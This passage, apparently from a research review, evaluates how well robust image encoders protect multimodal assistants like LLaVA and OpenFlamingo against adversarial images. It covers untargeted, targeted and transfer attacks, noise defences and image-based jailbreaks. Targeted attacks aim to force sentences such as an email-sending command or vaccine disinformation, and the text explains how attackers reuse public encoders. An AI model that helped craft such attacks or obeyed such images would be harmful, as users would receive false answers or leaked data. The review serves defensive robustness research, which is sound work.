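| LLaVA, VQAv2 | 74.5 / 2.9 / 0.0 | 66.9 / 33.8 / 21.8 | 71.7 / 34.9 / 23.0 | 63.2 / 41.0 / 31.7 | 68.3 / 40.7 / 30.5 |
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 79.7 / 1.5 / 1.1 | 73.5 / 31.6 / 21.2 | 79.1 / 34.2 / 19.5 | 66.9 / 28.5 / 21.6 | 74.1 / 30.9 / 22.8 |
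| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | 60.1 / 0.7 / 0.4 | 49.5 / 14.1 / 9.5 | 57.7 / 16.4 / 8.9 | 40.9 / 12.0 / 10.3 | 51.4 / 15.7 / 10.5 |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 23.8 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 16.6 / 3.5 / 2.1 | 21.6 / 4.1 / 1.9 | 15.4 / 2.1 / 1.8 | 18.6 / 3.4 / 2.9 |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 48.5 / 1.8 / 0.0 | 46.2 / 23.5 / 20.5 | 47.0 / 24.0 / 17.2 | 44.8 / 23.6 / 21.3 | 46.1 / 23.6 / 21.0 |

With the original CLIP, both assistants fail completely. LLaVA's caption score on COCO falls from 115.5 to 3.1 under attack at 4/255, which is 3% of the clean score and about what human captions score when shuffled among the images. With FARE⁴ it falls from 102.4 to 40.9, or 40% of the clean score. The score is an average, so some captions may still be accurate while others have nothing to do with the picture.

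TeCoA⁴ also keeps 40% of its clean score on COCO (35.3 out of 88.3). The attack removes the same proportion of both models' scores there, so FARE⁴ leads under attack because its clean score is higher. On average across the four datasets, TeCoA⁴ in LLaVA keeps slightly more of its clean score than FARE⁴ (43% against 40%), though this average mixes two kinds of score. This fits with how little attacks changed TeCoA⁴'s distance from the original CLIP. The absolute score matters more to someone using the assistant, and at 4/255 FARE⁴ in LLaVA scores higher on every dataset except VQAv2.

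FARE⁴ protects OpenFlamingo less well than LLaVA. Under attack, OpenFlamingo keeps 31% of the clean score on COCO, 20% on Flickr30k and 16% on TextVQA, compared with 40%, 37% and 39% for LLaVA. The two assistants differ in their language model, in how they take in the image and in which encoder outputs they use, and the experiment can't separate these causes. A robustness score therefore applies only to an encoder in a particular assistant, and a new assistant has to be tested separately.

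Absolute accuracy is lowest on questions about written text. With FARE⁴ at 4/255, LLaVA answers about one TextVQA question in nine correctly, and OpenFlamingo about one in 34. Reading depends on small details, which are probably easier to disturb than the overall content of a scene.

The results look best on VQAv2, where both assistants with FARE⁴ keep about 45% of their clean accuracy, but some of their correct answers may be guesses. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder against a weak attack, a single APGD run against one correct answer. LLaVA still scored 28.4% on VQAv2 at 4/255 and 26.3% at 8/255, so doubling the budget made almost no difference. The multi-stage procedure at 8/255 reduced the score to zero. Probably the single run had already ruined the image and the remaining correct answers were guesses.

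The multi-stage attack can eliminate lucky guesses with CLIP by forcing a wrong answer. Forcing a particular answer is much harder with FARE⁴, so more lucky guesses may still be scored as correct. Determining how much of LLaVA's remaining 30.5% depends on seeing the picture would require its score on the same questions without any image.

### The effect of a stronger attack

Schlarmann and Hein earlier used a single attack in single precision. Schlarmann and colleagues compared this attack with the multi-stage attack on OpenFlamingo, using 200 images from each of COCO and VQAv2.

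| Attack | Average running time | CLIP, COCO at 4/255 | FARE⁴, COCO at 2/255 | FARE⁴, COCO at 4/255 | FARE⁴, VQAv2 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older single attack | 5 h 8 min | 2.9 | 67.9 | 55.6 | 29.8 |
| Multi-stage attack | 40 min | 1.1 | 30.4 | 21.7 | 21.4 |

OpenFlamingo with FARE⁴ scores 74.1 on clean COCO images. Under the older attack, it seems to lose almost nothing at 2/255 and to keep three quarters of that score at 4/255. Under the newer attack at 4/255, it keeps less than a third. The two tests at 4/255 use the same encoder and budget, so the older attack missed many harmful alterations.

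This weakness is easy to overlook because the older attack lowers scores to 2.9 on the undefended assistant, which uses the original CLIP. Nearly any competent attack breaks CLIP, so a researcher who tested only that assistant might wrongly conclude that the older attack was strong enough. Harmful alterations are harder to find for a robust encoder, so the quality of the search matters more there. The newer attack is also about eight times faster, so limited computing power is not a good reason to use the older one.

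Malik and colleagues found an equally large effect in LLaVA two years later. They trained LLaVA's connector and language model on each encoder's outputs instead of using the simple swap, and made new versions of FARE⁴ and Sim-CLIP⁴ for images of 336 by 336 pixels rather than 224 by 224, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Schlarmann and colleagues. Within their study, however, they tested both attacks on the same assistants. The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO.

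| Encoder | Clean | Single run, 4/255 | Single run, 8/255 | Multi-stage, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE⁴ | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 106.8 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 15.0 |

FARE⁴ loses 19 points when the budget of the single run is doubled, and another 31 when the attack is switched to the multi-stage one without changing the budget. So a paper that states the budget but not the attack leaves out the more important of the two. A good part of the loss at 8/255 is expected, since this is twice the budget FARE⁴ was trained against.

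The results for question answering are similar but less extreme. Malik and colleagues used four sets of questions: TextVQA, VQAv2, OKVQA (which requires outside knowledge) and VizWiz (which contains questions blind people asked about their own photographs). FARE⁴'s average accuracy across the four sets at 8/255 fell from 25.9% under the single run to 14.2% under the multi-stage attack.

### The higher scores of Sim-CLIP and SLADE

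Hossain and Imteaj report much better results for Sim-CLIP and for their later method, SLADE. The table gives LLaVA's COCO scores on clean images and under attack at 4/255. The SLADE scores come from LLaVA-13B and the others from LLaVA-7B.

| Source | CLIP | FARE⁴ | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 115.5 → 3.1 | 102.4 → 40.9 | |
| Hossain and Imteaj, Sim-CLIP | 121.9 → 13.5 | 119.4 → 83.5 | Sim-CLIP⁴: 122.3 → 90.3 |
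| Hossain and Imteaj, SLADE | 125.9 → 17.5 | 124.4 → 90.5 | SLADE⁴: 126.3 → 96.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, AdPO | 115.5 → 3.1 | 102.4 → 40.9 | AdPO⁴: 109.2 → 47.8 |

The fair comparison is with FARE⁴ in the same row, where Sim-CLIP⁴ leads by about 7 points and SLADE⁴ by about 6. Both score more than twice as high as FARE⁴ does in the first row, but FARE⁴ itself also scores more than twice as high in these two tests as in the first, so most of that difference must come from the tests.

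The undefended CLIP's scores suggest that the attacks in both tests were weak. It kept 13.5 and 17.5 points at 4/255, compared with 12.9 in Malik and colleagues' single run and 3.1 under the multi-stage attack in the original test.

The other is the order of the encoders. Training at 4/255 should protect better against attacks at 4/255 than training at 2/255 does, and in Schlarmann and colleagues' test of LLaVA, FARE⁴ beat FARE² by about 10 points. In the Sim-CLIP test, however, FARE² beat FARE⁴ by 86.4 to 83.5, and Sim-CLIP² beat Sim-CLIP⁴ by 93.5 to 90.3. SLADE² also beat SLADE⁴ in the SLADE test, by 100.5 to 96.3. If the attack fails on most images, the average mainly measures how well the encoder handles lightly disturbed pictures, and encoders with milder training are better at that.

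Attack strength can't fully explain the difference between the two sets of results, because the clean scores differ too. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, Schlarmann and colleagues measured 119.1 for CLIP and 101.4 for FARE⁴ on clean COCO images. The SLADE supplement reports 125.9 and 124.4. A slightly easier set of images would not explain this either, because CLIP's score is only 7 points higher in the supplement, while FARE⁴'s is 23 points higher. The two groups may have used different versions of FARE⁴ or different settings for the assistant.

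In the Sim-CLIP results, OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP scores 48.5 on OKVQA with clean images, 1.8 at 2/255 and 0.0 at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues had published exactly the same three figures for a different dataset, VQAv2. This could be a copying error, so comparisons with that row are best avoided.

A lead of 6 or 7 points under a weak attack may disappear under a strong one. Malik and colleagues checked Sim-CLIP independently by attacking it and FARE⁴ in the same way. Sim-CLIP⁴ did worse than FARE⁴ on COCO and Flickr30k under both the single run and the multi-stage attack. Under the multi-stage attack it also did worse on TextVQA and VizWiz, but better on VQAv2 (21.8% against 19.1%) and OKVQA (12.8% against 8.1%). Malik and colleagues trained the rest of the assistant on each encoder's outputs, which should, if anything, have helped Sim-CLIP, because its loss does not hold the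 vectors to their original positions. They were promoting other encoders, so they had no obvious reason to favour FARE over Sim-CLIP. Their results give little support to the claim that Sim-CLIP is generally more robust.

### The gains of AdPO

The evidence for AdPO is stronger. Liu and colleagues describe an attack with 100 steps of APGD and score thresholds like those of Schlarmann and colleagues, and their figures for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE are almost identical to the earlier ones. In LLaVA at 4/255, AdPO⁴ scores 47.8 on COCO against 40.9 for FARE⁴, and 24.1 against 22.8 on Flickr30k. The differences in question answering are small. AdPO⁴ leads by 32.4% to 30.5% on VQAv2 and trails by 10.1% to 10.9% on TextVQA. Part of its gain on COCO reflects better captions on clean images, as it keeps 44% of its clean score under attack and FARE⁴ keeps 40%.

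The close agreement of the older figures is reassuring only if Liu and colleagues measured them again. If they took the figures from the earlier paper, they tested only AdPO with their version of the attack and their selection of images, and any difference from the original test would affect only AdPO's score.

The OpenFlamingo results give some reason for caution. AdPO² beats AdPO⁴ at 4/255 on all four datasets (29.4 to 25.9 on COCO), although Liu and colleagues write that AdPO⁴ is the more robust of the two. The Sim-CLIP and SLADE tests show the same reversal. But FARE shows the expected order on every dataset in the same OpenFlamingo results, and in LLaVA, AdPO⁴ beats AdPO² on COCO by 7 points, as expected.

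Liu and colleagues also attacked VQAv2 with Carlini and Wagner's method, which optimises a different loss, and with a variant that produces smoother changes. AdPO⁴ scored 33.1% and 32.8% against these and 32.4% against APGD. Clean scores in the same comparison range from 70.0% to 70.5% even though no attack alters clean images, so differences of this size are probably noise. All three attacks follow gradients, as did the older attack on OpenFlamingo, and their similar results do not rule out a much better search.

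Malik and colleagues confirm part of the gain. When they tested both encoders on COCO and VQAv2 with the multi-stage attack, AdPO did better than FARE⁴ on both clean and attacked images. But both encoders remained weak, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the requirement that a replacement encoder's outputs stay compatible with CLIP's. So AdPO is probably somewhat more robust than FARE, but its advantage is small compared with the performance either loses under a strong attack.

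### Targeted attacks

Someone who wants to spread a false claim or send users to a fraudulent website needs the assistant to produce a particular sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA with six such sentences:

- a command that would make an assistant with access to an email tool send a message to the attacker;
- "Vaccines are dangerous", followed by a link;
- an insult to the user, with a refusal to answer any further;
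- advice to sell one's stocks because the markets are crashing;
- an instruction to visit a link;
- "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination".

They attacked 25 images for each sentence with 10,000 iterations of APGD. For the last sentence they chose stock photographs of patients and syringes, which would make the false caption more believable. The other images were random COCO images. An attack counted as successful only if the output contained the exact sentence.

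All 150 attacks on the original CLIP succeeded, even at 2/255. At that budget, none succeeded against any of the four robust encoders. At 4/255, five attacks succeeded against TeCoA² (3.3%) and three against FARE² (2.0%); five of these eight involved the sentence about selling stocks. TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴ withstood all 150 attacks at 4/255.

At 2/255, the attack's success depended on the number of iterations. When Schlarmann and colleagues ran only 500 against the original CLIP, the success rate fell from 100% to 59.3%, so an assistant with no defence would have seemed to resist about two attacks in five. The insult appeared for all 25 images, but the email command appeared for only 7. At 4/255, 500 iterations were enough for the attack on CLIP to succeed every time.

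In the supplement to SLADE, Hossain and Imteaj also varied the length of the attack on robust encoders. They used two target sentences with ten images each, at 4/255. No attack on TeCoA⁴ had succeeded after 1,000 iterations, but three of the twenty had after 20,000. No attack on FARE⁴ or SLADE⁴ succeeded at either length. TeCoA⁴ had resisted every attack in the earlier test with 10,000 iterations, so its failures here could be due to the longer attack, the different sentences or some other difference between the tests. The result for FARE⁴ is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than one might expect from 20,000 iterations, because this attack succeeded against the original CLIP in only 11 of 20 cases after 1,000 iterations, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' attack succeeded every time after only 500 at the same budget. Either the sentences were harder or the attack made slower progress.

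Two other tests at 4/255, by Hossain and Imteaj in the Sim-CLIP paper and by Liu and colleagues, gave similar results. Each used five sentences with 20 images per sentence, and in each, three of the 100 attacks succeeded against FARE² and none against FARE⁴. One attack succeeded against Sim-CLIP² and none against AdPO², but 100 attacks are too few to show that either is better than FARE².

A targeted attack can make the answer wrong even when it fails to produce the attacker's sentence. In the Sim-CLIP test, LLaVA with FARE² almost never produced that sentence, but its captions for the attacked images had a CIDEr score of only 23.5, compared with 75.3 with FARE⁴. In one of Schlarmann and colleagues' examples, the picture shows a skier in a red jacket on a snowy hill, and the target is the sentence about selling stocks. With FARE⁴, LLaVA described the attacked image as a man standing in front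 of a computer screen, and with TeCoA⁴ it gave nearly the same wrong description. The attack may have moved the image's vectors towards something like a trading floor, but not close enough to produce the exact words. Both encoders resisted the attack by the strict measure, but a user who asked about the picture would have received a false answer.

Schlarmann and colleagues conclude in their abstract that stealthy attacks by someone who supplies manipulated images are "no longer possible" once FARE replaces CLIP. Their results with FARE⁴ support this for attacks that try to make the assistant output a chosen sentence, at budgets up to 4/255. The claim is too strong in general, because an untargeted attack on the same assistant removes almost half of its caption score even at 2/255.

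The later test by Malik and colleagues also went up to 8/255. They used 25 COCO images, three target captions for each and again 10,000 iterations. They describe FARE⁴'s resistance at lower budgets as partial, and report that at 8/255 the attacks were once more "largely successful". As in their untargeted tests, they had trained the rest of LLaVA on the encoder's outputs, so the larger budget was not the only change from the original experiment. But that training seems unlikely to have made FARE⁴ much easier to attack, so the larger budget probably explains the different result.

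It is less clear whether an attack at 8/255 is stealthy. Schlarmann and colleagues thought that an attentive user might notice a change of 4/255, and a change of 8/255 is easier to see, especially in smooth areas such as a clear sky. But someone who comes across a picture online may have no reason to look closely. An attacker has even less reason to keep the change small when an automated system reads web pages with no person watching.

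### Sampling error and the type of change

With 500 questions, an accuracy of about 30% has a sampling error of roughly 4 points in either direction at the usual 95% level. LLaVA's scores on VQAv2 at 4/255 with TeCoA⁴ (31.7%), FARE⁴ (30.5%) and AdPO⁴ (32.4%) differ by less than that. If the encoders were tested on the same questions, the comparison between them is more precise, but the published averages are not enough to calculate by how much. The gap between FARE⁴ and the original CLIP, which scores zero, is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

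All 150 targeted attacks on FARE⁴ at 4/255 failed, but a larger test could still find some successes. If an attack worked on 2% of images, 150 attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. Even that low rate could be enough for someone who wants to spread a false claim, because they can try many photographs and publish only one that works. With a hundred photographs, they would have an 87% chance of at least one success. The actual rate may be far lower or even zero, but 150 attempts are too few to rule out a rate that would be useful to such an attacker.

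Schlarmann and colleagues' attacks on assistants also all limit how far any single pixel value may move (an ℓ∞ limit). FARE and TeCoA trained against this kind of change, so the test suits them. An attacker could instead place a sticker in one corner of a picture, which changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone, or limit the sum of the squared changes, which allows large changes in some places if others stay small. The scores in this section do not predict how a swapped-in encoder would handle either attack.

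The scores are upper bounds for attacks within the ℓ∞ limit, since further searching can only lower them on the same images. Nobody has proved that LLaVA with FARE⁴ would score near 40.9 on COCO against the worst change that limit allows.

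## Attacks made without full knowledge of the target

Someone who posts altered pictures on the web usually doesn't know which assistant will read them, so they have to rely on transferred attacks, which are built on one model and used against another. These attacks work well against assistants with the original CLIP. Replacing it with a robust encoder stops them almost completely if they were built on the original CLIP, but is much less effective if they were built on a robust encoder.

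### The shared encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues reused the COCO images they had altered at 4/255 in their white-box attacks on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP. They showed each set to both assistants, with the original encoder and with each robust one. The table gives the CIDEr scores.

| Images prepared on | Target | CLIP | TeCoA² | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
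| OpenFlamingo with CLIP | LLaVA | 25.5 | 102.5 | 115.9 | 93.5 | 108.8 |
| LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA | 3.1 | 105.7 | 115.5 | 95.7 | 105.3 |
| LLaVA with CLIP | OpenFlamingo | 8.3 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 75.7 |
| OpenFlamingo with CLIP | OpenFlamingo | 1.1 | 79.0 | 85.5 | 69.9 | 79.9 |

Adversarial images prepared on OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's score from 115.5 to 25.5, although the two assistants have different language models and take in images differently. With the FARE⁴ encoder, LLaVA scores 108.8 on the same images. Images prepared on LLaVA cut OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3, a larger proportional drop.

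That is higher than its clean score of 102.4, but the alterations are unlikely to have improved the captions. The 500 attacked images are probably a little easier to caption than the full set used for the clean score, so the attack may have caused a small loss that these figures don't show. Malik and colleagues found almost no loss in their own transfer test, where an assistant with FARE⁴ scored 117.4 on images prepared on CLIP at 4/255 and 117.9 on clean images. However, they had retrained their assistants around each encoder, so they did not test the effect of swapping the encoder without retraining.

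The attack most likely transfers because the two assistants share an encoder, and both language models receive the image only through it. Malik and colleagues found that even among assistants with the same language model, images prepared on one often did little harm to another with an unrelated encoder. They conclude that the encoder largely determines whether an attack transfers.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked only the image encoder. It altered images to turn the encoder's patch vectors away from their original directions, without using a question, a caption or any other part of the assistant. At 4/255, this cut LLaVA's COCO score to 7.1 and OpenFlamingo's to 3.7. It also lowered LLaVA's F1 score on POPE from 84.5 to 42.8. By contrast, images that a white-box attack had tuned to spoil captions did little damage to question answering, and vice versa.

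Mei and colleagues also prove that a linear connector, like the one in the original LLaVA, cannot cancel such a disturbance. If W is the connector's matrix and an attack moves a patch vector by d, the connector's output moves by Wd, and

$$\|Wd\| \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|d\|$$

Here σ_min(W) is the smallest singular value of W, the least factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If it is 0.2 and the attack moves a patch vector by 10 units, the language model's input moves by at least 2 units. The result requires σ_min(W) to be greater than zero, and it doesn't cover the two-layer connector of LLaVA-1.5. A shift of 2 units may also leave the language model's answer unchanged, so the measured scores are better evidence of whether the attack changes the answer.

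The damage from an attack also depends on which vectors it targets. When Mei and colleagues attacked only CLIP's summary vector at 4/255, LLaVA scored 25.5 on COCO, compared with 7.1 when they attacked the patch vectors. FARE's training loss uses only the summary vector, so attacking the patch vectors is a useful test of whether FARE also protects them.

### Images prepared on a robust encoder

Malik and colleagues created attack images on assistants with four encoders and tested each set on all four. Two of the encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, are larger networks with their own adversarial pretraining, not modified copies of LLaVA's CLIP encoder. The table gives COCO scores at 8/255.

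| Images prepared on | Target: CLIP | Target: FARE⁴ | Target: AdvXL-H | Target: AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE⁴ | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Attack images prepared on CLIP barely affect FARE⁴, but those prepared on FARE⁴ cut the CLIP assistant's score by almost two thirds. At 4/255, the images prepared on FARE⁴ do less damage, and the CLIP assistant still scores 88.8. The same asymmetry appears in question answering on VQAv2 at 8/255, where images prepared on FARE⁴ lower the CLIP assistant's accuracy from 75.7% to 44.5%, while those prepared on CLIP leave FARE⁴ almost unchanged at 66.3%.

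Mei and colleagues found the same asymmetry with the simple swap. Their table for COCO at 8/255 also includes TeCoA⁴. They attacked only the encoder in these tests.

| Images prepared on | LLaVA: CLIP | LLaVA: TeCoA⁴ | LLaVA: FARE⁴ | OpenFlamingo: CLIP | OpenFlamingo: TeCoA⁴ | OpenFlamingo: FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 79.7 | 66.9 | 74.1 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 3.6 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
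| TeCoA⁴ | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 17.7 | 20.8 | 22.6 |
| FARE⁴ | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 26.3 | 42.7 | 36.4 |

Mei and colleagues propose that CLIP can be misled by faint, fragile patterns that a robust encoder filters out, so an attack that misleads FARE⁴ has to change the image in ways that alter its content for other encoders too. They tracked the patch vectors during the attacks and found that images prepared on FARE⁴ moved CLIP's vectors a long way, while images prepared on CLIP hardly moved FARE⁴'s. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because one would expect large movements in the vectors wherever an attack transfers.

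Robustness alone can't explain why attack images prepared on FARE⁴ transfer well to the CLIP assistant. The AdvXL encoders withstand attacks better than FARE⁴, yet images prepared on them lower the CLIP assistant's score by only about a tenth. FARE⁴ is a fine-tuned copy of CLIP, which probably helps its images transfer. But robustness does seem to contribute, since images prepared on AdvXL-H, which is unrelated to FARE⁴, harm FARE⁴ more than images prepared on CLIP do.

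With a perturbation budget of 16/255, images prepared on FARE⁴ also harm assistants that use other encoders. Mei and colleagues tested three. MiniGPT-4's COCO score fell from 96.7 to 8.9, mPLUG-Owl2's from 132.3 to 88.0 and Qwen-VL's from 138.5 to 101.4. Images prepared on CLIP lowered the scores less, to 55.2, 124.9 and 131.2 respectively.

In the second table, images prepared on TeCoA⁴ reduce the score of LLaVA with FARE⁴ to 25.1, while images prepared on FARE⁴ itself reduce it only to 48.6. A direct attack should normally do at least as well as a transferred one, so the direct attack must have missed many harmful alterations. The multi-stage attack of Malik and colleagues reduced the score of their FARE⁴ assistant to 17.9 at the same budget. The score of 48.6 therefore reflects the limits of this particular attack more than the strength of FARE⁴.

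### An attacker who knows about the swap

Schlarmann and colleagues have published their robust encoders, so an attacker who suspects that an assistant uses FARE⁴ can download it. They don't need to know the language model. Images prepared on the encoder alone at 8/255 reduce the caption scores of both LLaVA and OpenFlamingo by about half, and images prepared on TeCoA⁴ reduce them by about 70% or more. If the attacker also knows that the rest of the assistant is LLaVA, they can build an exact copy and run a full white-box attack on it.

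An operator could train a private version of FARE with little compute, but this would probably not help much. Adversarial images transfer from one to the other of TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴, even though the two encoders were trained with different losses. A private encoder that differed from the public FARE⁴ only in its random seed or training images would be even more similar to it.

The public encoders also help an attacker who doesn't know whether the target uses CLIP or a robust version of it. In tests by Mei and colleagues, LLaVA scored about 25 or less on attack images prepared on TeCoA⁴, whichever of the three encoders it used, while images prepared on CLIP worked only against LLaVA with CLIP. They consider defence against images prepared on robust encoders an unsolved problem.

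These results are for perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the limit used to train FARE⁴. The near-perfect scores in the 2024 transfer test are a good guide to how well replacing CLIP with FARE⁴ protects an assistant from images made to attack ordinary CLIP assistants. But they don't show that an attacker needs full access to an assistant with FARE⁴ to harm it.

### Images prepared on several encoders at once

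An attacker who doesn't know the target's encoder can also look for an alteration that misleads many encoders at once. Malik and colleagues used images altered this way from MultiTrust, a set of tests for assistants. The encoders used to create the attack included ConvNeXt-L, SigLIP and three sizes of ViT, and the attack budget was 16/255. Each assistant described 100 altered photographs, and GPT-4 judged whether it had named the main object correctly.

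Two encoders with adversarial pretraining on images and text, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, had 10–12% higher accuracy than the next-best robust encoders. The test used only 100 photographs, so a gap of this size could be partly chance. The encoders named as the basis for the attack are all ordinary ones, and robust encoders handle images prepared on ordinary encoders best. An attack prepared on a combination of robust encoders would be a harder test.

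*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) shows how much an attack's success depends on the number of encoders used to compute it. The attack is a single pattern, with a budget of 12/255, that can be added to any picture. None of the four target assistants used an encoder involved in computing the pattern. The table gives the percentage drop in each assistant's COCO caption score.

| Encoders available to the attack | OpenFlamingo-3B | LLaVA-7B | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP2 |
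|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 18.9 |
| 16 | 39.6 | 21.0 | 23.2 | 44.8 |
| 64 | 53.3 | 29.6 | 28.6 | 64.1 |

An attacker doesn't need the target's own encoder, but the attack is much weaker without it. Images prepared on OpenFlamingo, which shares LLaVA's encoder, removed 78% of LLaVA's score at a third of this budget. Part of that difference arises because the weaker attack used one pattern for every picture, which is harder than altering each picture separately.

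None of these assistants had a robust encoder, so the table doesn't show the effect of swapping one in. *X-Transfer Attacks* reports that adversarial training fails to protect encoders against other types of change, such as a patch that covers part of the picture. This supports the concern that results for small changes to every pixel are a poor guide to how well an encoder resists stickers.

An attack can also fit one text too closely. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered animal photographs to make them less similar to sentences of the form "A photo of a …". All the altered images became less similar to that sentence, but only 64.8% became less similar to fuller descriptions of the animal. When the comparison also used separate parts of the image, the share was 28.6%, and some images matched the correct description better than before.

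Zhang and colleagues conclude that TeCoA trains on attacks that are too narrow. Their method, SAFT, trains against attacks on several descriptions of each class at once. With a smaller CLIP network and attacks at 1/255, SAFT classified an average of 35.4% of images correctly on 15 datasets, compared with 26.0% for TeCoA and 17.9% for FARE. FARE was best on clean images, with 58.7% against 55.3% for SAFT. These scores measure only classification. Because the SAFT loss is based on cosine similarity, it does not constrain the length of the image vectors, so even if SAFT classifies well, it may be a poor replacement encoder for an assistant that has already been trained.

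### Random noise as a cheaper defence

Swapping the encoder requires training a new one, but Malik and colleagues tested a defence that needs no training. They kept the original CLIP and added random noise to every image before the assistant processed it. Under the multi-stage attack, this raised LLaVA's scores from near zero to about the level of assistants with robust encoders, and scores on clean images hardly fell.

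They base their explanation on feature drift, their term for how far noise moves the encoder's vectors. CLIP was trained on a huge variety of pictures, so adding moderate noise to a clean photograph barely changes its vectors. An attack depends on a precise pattern of pixel changes, and the attacked image's vectors lie in an unstable region that CLIP's training didn't cover. Noise disrupts the pattern, so these vectors move much further than those of a clean image.

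As Malik and colleagues increased the noise, the vectors of an attacked image moved closer to those of its clean original. Their cosine similarity, measured after the connector, rose from 0.53 to 0.71. In the team's own most robust assistant, the similarity was already about 0.95 and hardly changed, leaving little room for improvement. Noise also helped FARE⁴ less than it helped the original CLIP.

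An attacker who expects noise can average the loss over several noisy copies of the image, which favours alterations that work whatever noise the assistant adds. Malik and colleagues tested this attack with a range of noise that covered the range used by the defence, and the defence still raised the scores substantially. They concede that the protection does not extend to "fully white-box adaptive adversaries", who can design the whole attack around the defence. They recommend noise only as a practical defence against attackers who don't know what happens to the image before the assistant reads it. They call this a black-box setting, although the attacker has the assistant's weights and gradients.

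The similar scores therefore do not show that adding noise protects as well as replacing the encoder. Only FARE⁴'s white-box scores come from attacks with access to the complete defended system. Averaging over noisy copies is also just one possible adaptive attack, and its strength depends on how many copies and steps the attacker can run. Noise is still worth adding when an operator cannot replace the encoder, because it has almost no downside and stops attacks that don't account for it.

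Adding a warning to the prompt takes even less work, but it protects much less. Malik and colleagues told assistants that the image might be altered or that it definitely was, and in other tests put random text before the request. With the original CLIP, these prompts brought only marginal gains under the multi-stage attack at 8/255.

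## Image-based jailbreaks

In an image-based jailbreak, the attacker is the assistant's user, who supplies an image to get an answer the assistant would normally refuse to give, such as how to build a bomb. Swapping in a robust encoder removes most of the effect of such images at moderate perturbation budgets. The assistant still answers harmful requests that it would have answered without the attack, and the robust encoder helps little when the request is written in the image itself.

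### One image for many requests

In a caption attack, the attacker targets one picture and wants either any wrong answer or one exact sentence, whereas a jailbreak image can be reused with many different requests. The attacker optimises the image on a small collection of harmful texts to make the assistant more likely to produce similar text. If the attack works, the assistant complies in its own words, so a person or another model has to judge each answer because there is no fixed sentence to search for.

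Most tests of robust encoders use VisualAdv, an attack that Qi and colleagues published in 2023. The attack uses a collection of 66 derogatory sentences about particular groups of people, according to *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024). The attack images work best on requests close to that subject, so the choice of sentences affects the results.

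The attack budgets are much larger than the 4/255 used to train FARE⁴. An attacker can change a pixel value of 120 to anything between 104 and 136 at 16/255, between 56 and 184 at 64/255, and between 0 and 248 at 128/255, which is enough to replace most of the picture.

### The test with 40 harmful prompts

Schlarmann and colleagues ran VisualAdv against LLaVA-1.5 with three encoders. They optimised the images separately for each encoder and perturbation budget, so these were white-box attacks. They submitted the images with 40 harmful prompts about identity (hatred of particular groups), disinformation, crime and threats to humanity. The table gives the number of prompts that led to a harmful answer.

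| Budget | CLIP | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

With an unaltered image, LLaVA with the original CLIP gave 12 harmful answers. These reflect the language model's own tendency to comply, so the attack's effect is the increase over that number. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack adds 12 harmful answers with CLIP and 2 with FARE⁴. At 32/255 it adds 16 and 3, and at 64/255 it adds 24 and 10. FARE⁴ therefore removes about four fifths of the increase at the two lower budgets and a little over half at the highest.

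Replacing the image encoder does not change the language model's own tendency to comply with harmful requests. With FARE⁴ and an unaltered picture, LLaVA still answers about a third of the prompts harmfully, because whether it refuses depends mainly on how its language model was trained. An operator who wants fewer harmful answers has to change the language model or filter its output. Schlarmann and colleagues state that their method does not defend the language side of the system.

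Forty prompts are enough to detect only large differences. For a rate near 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} \approx 0.079$$

which gives a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points, or 6 prompts. The margin for a difference between two such rates is about 22 points, or 9 prompts, if the two results are independent.

CLIP and FARE⁴ differ by 9 prompts at 16/255, which is borderline, and by 12 and 13 at the higher budgets, which is fairly clear evidence of protection. The rise for FARE⁴ from 13 without an attack to 23 at 64/255 is slightly larger than the margin, so the protection probably weakens. The smaller rises to 15 and 16 could be chance, and so could every difference between TeCoA⁴ and FARE⁴. Because all the encoders were tested on the same prompts, the comparisons are probably somewhat more precise than the margin implies, but the totals aren't enough to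 calculate by how much.

These margins cover only the choice of prompts. Each count also seems to depend on a single attack image, and another run of the optimisation might produce a more harmful one.

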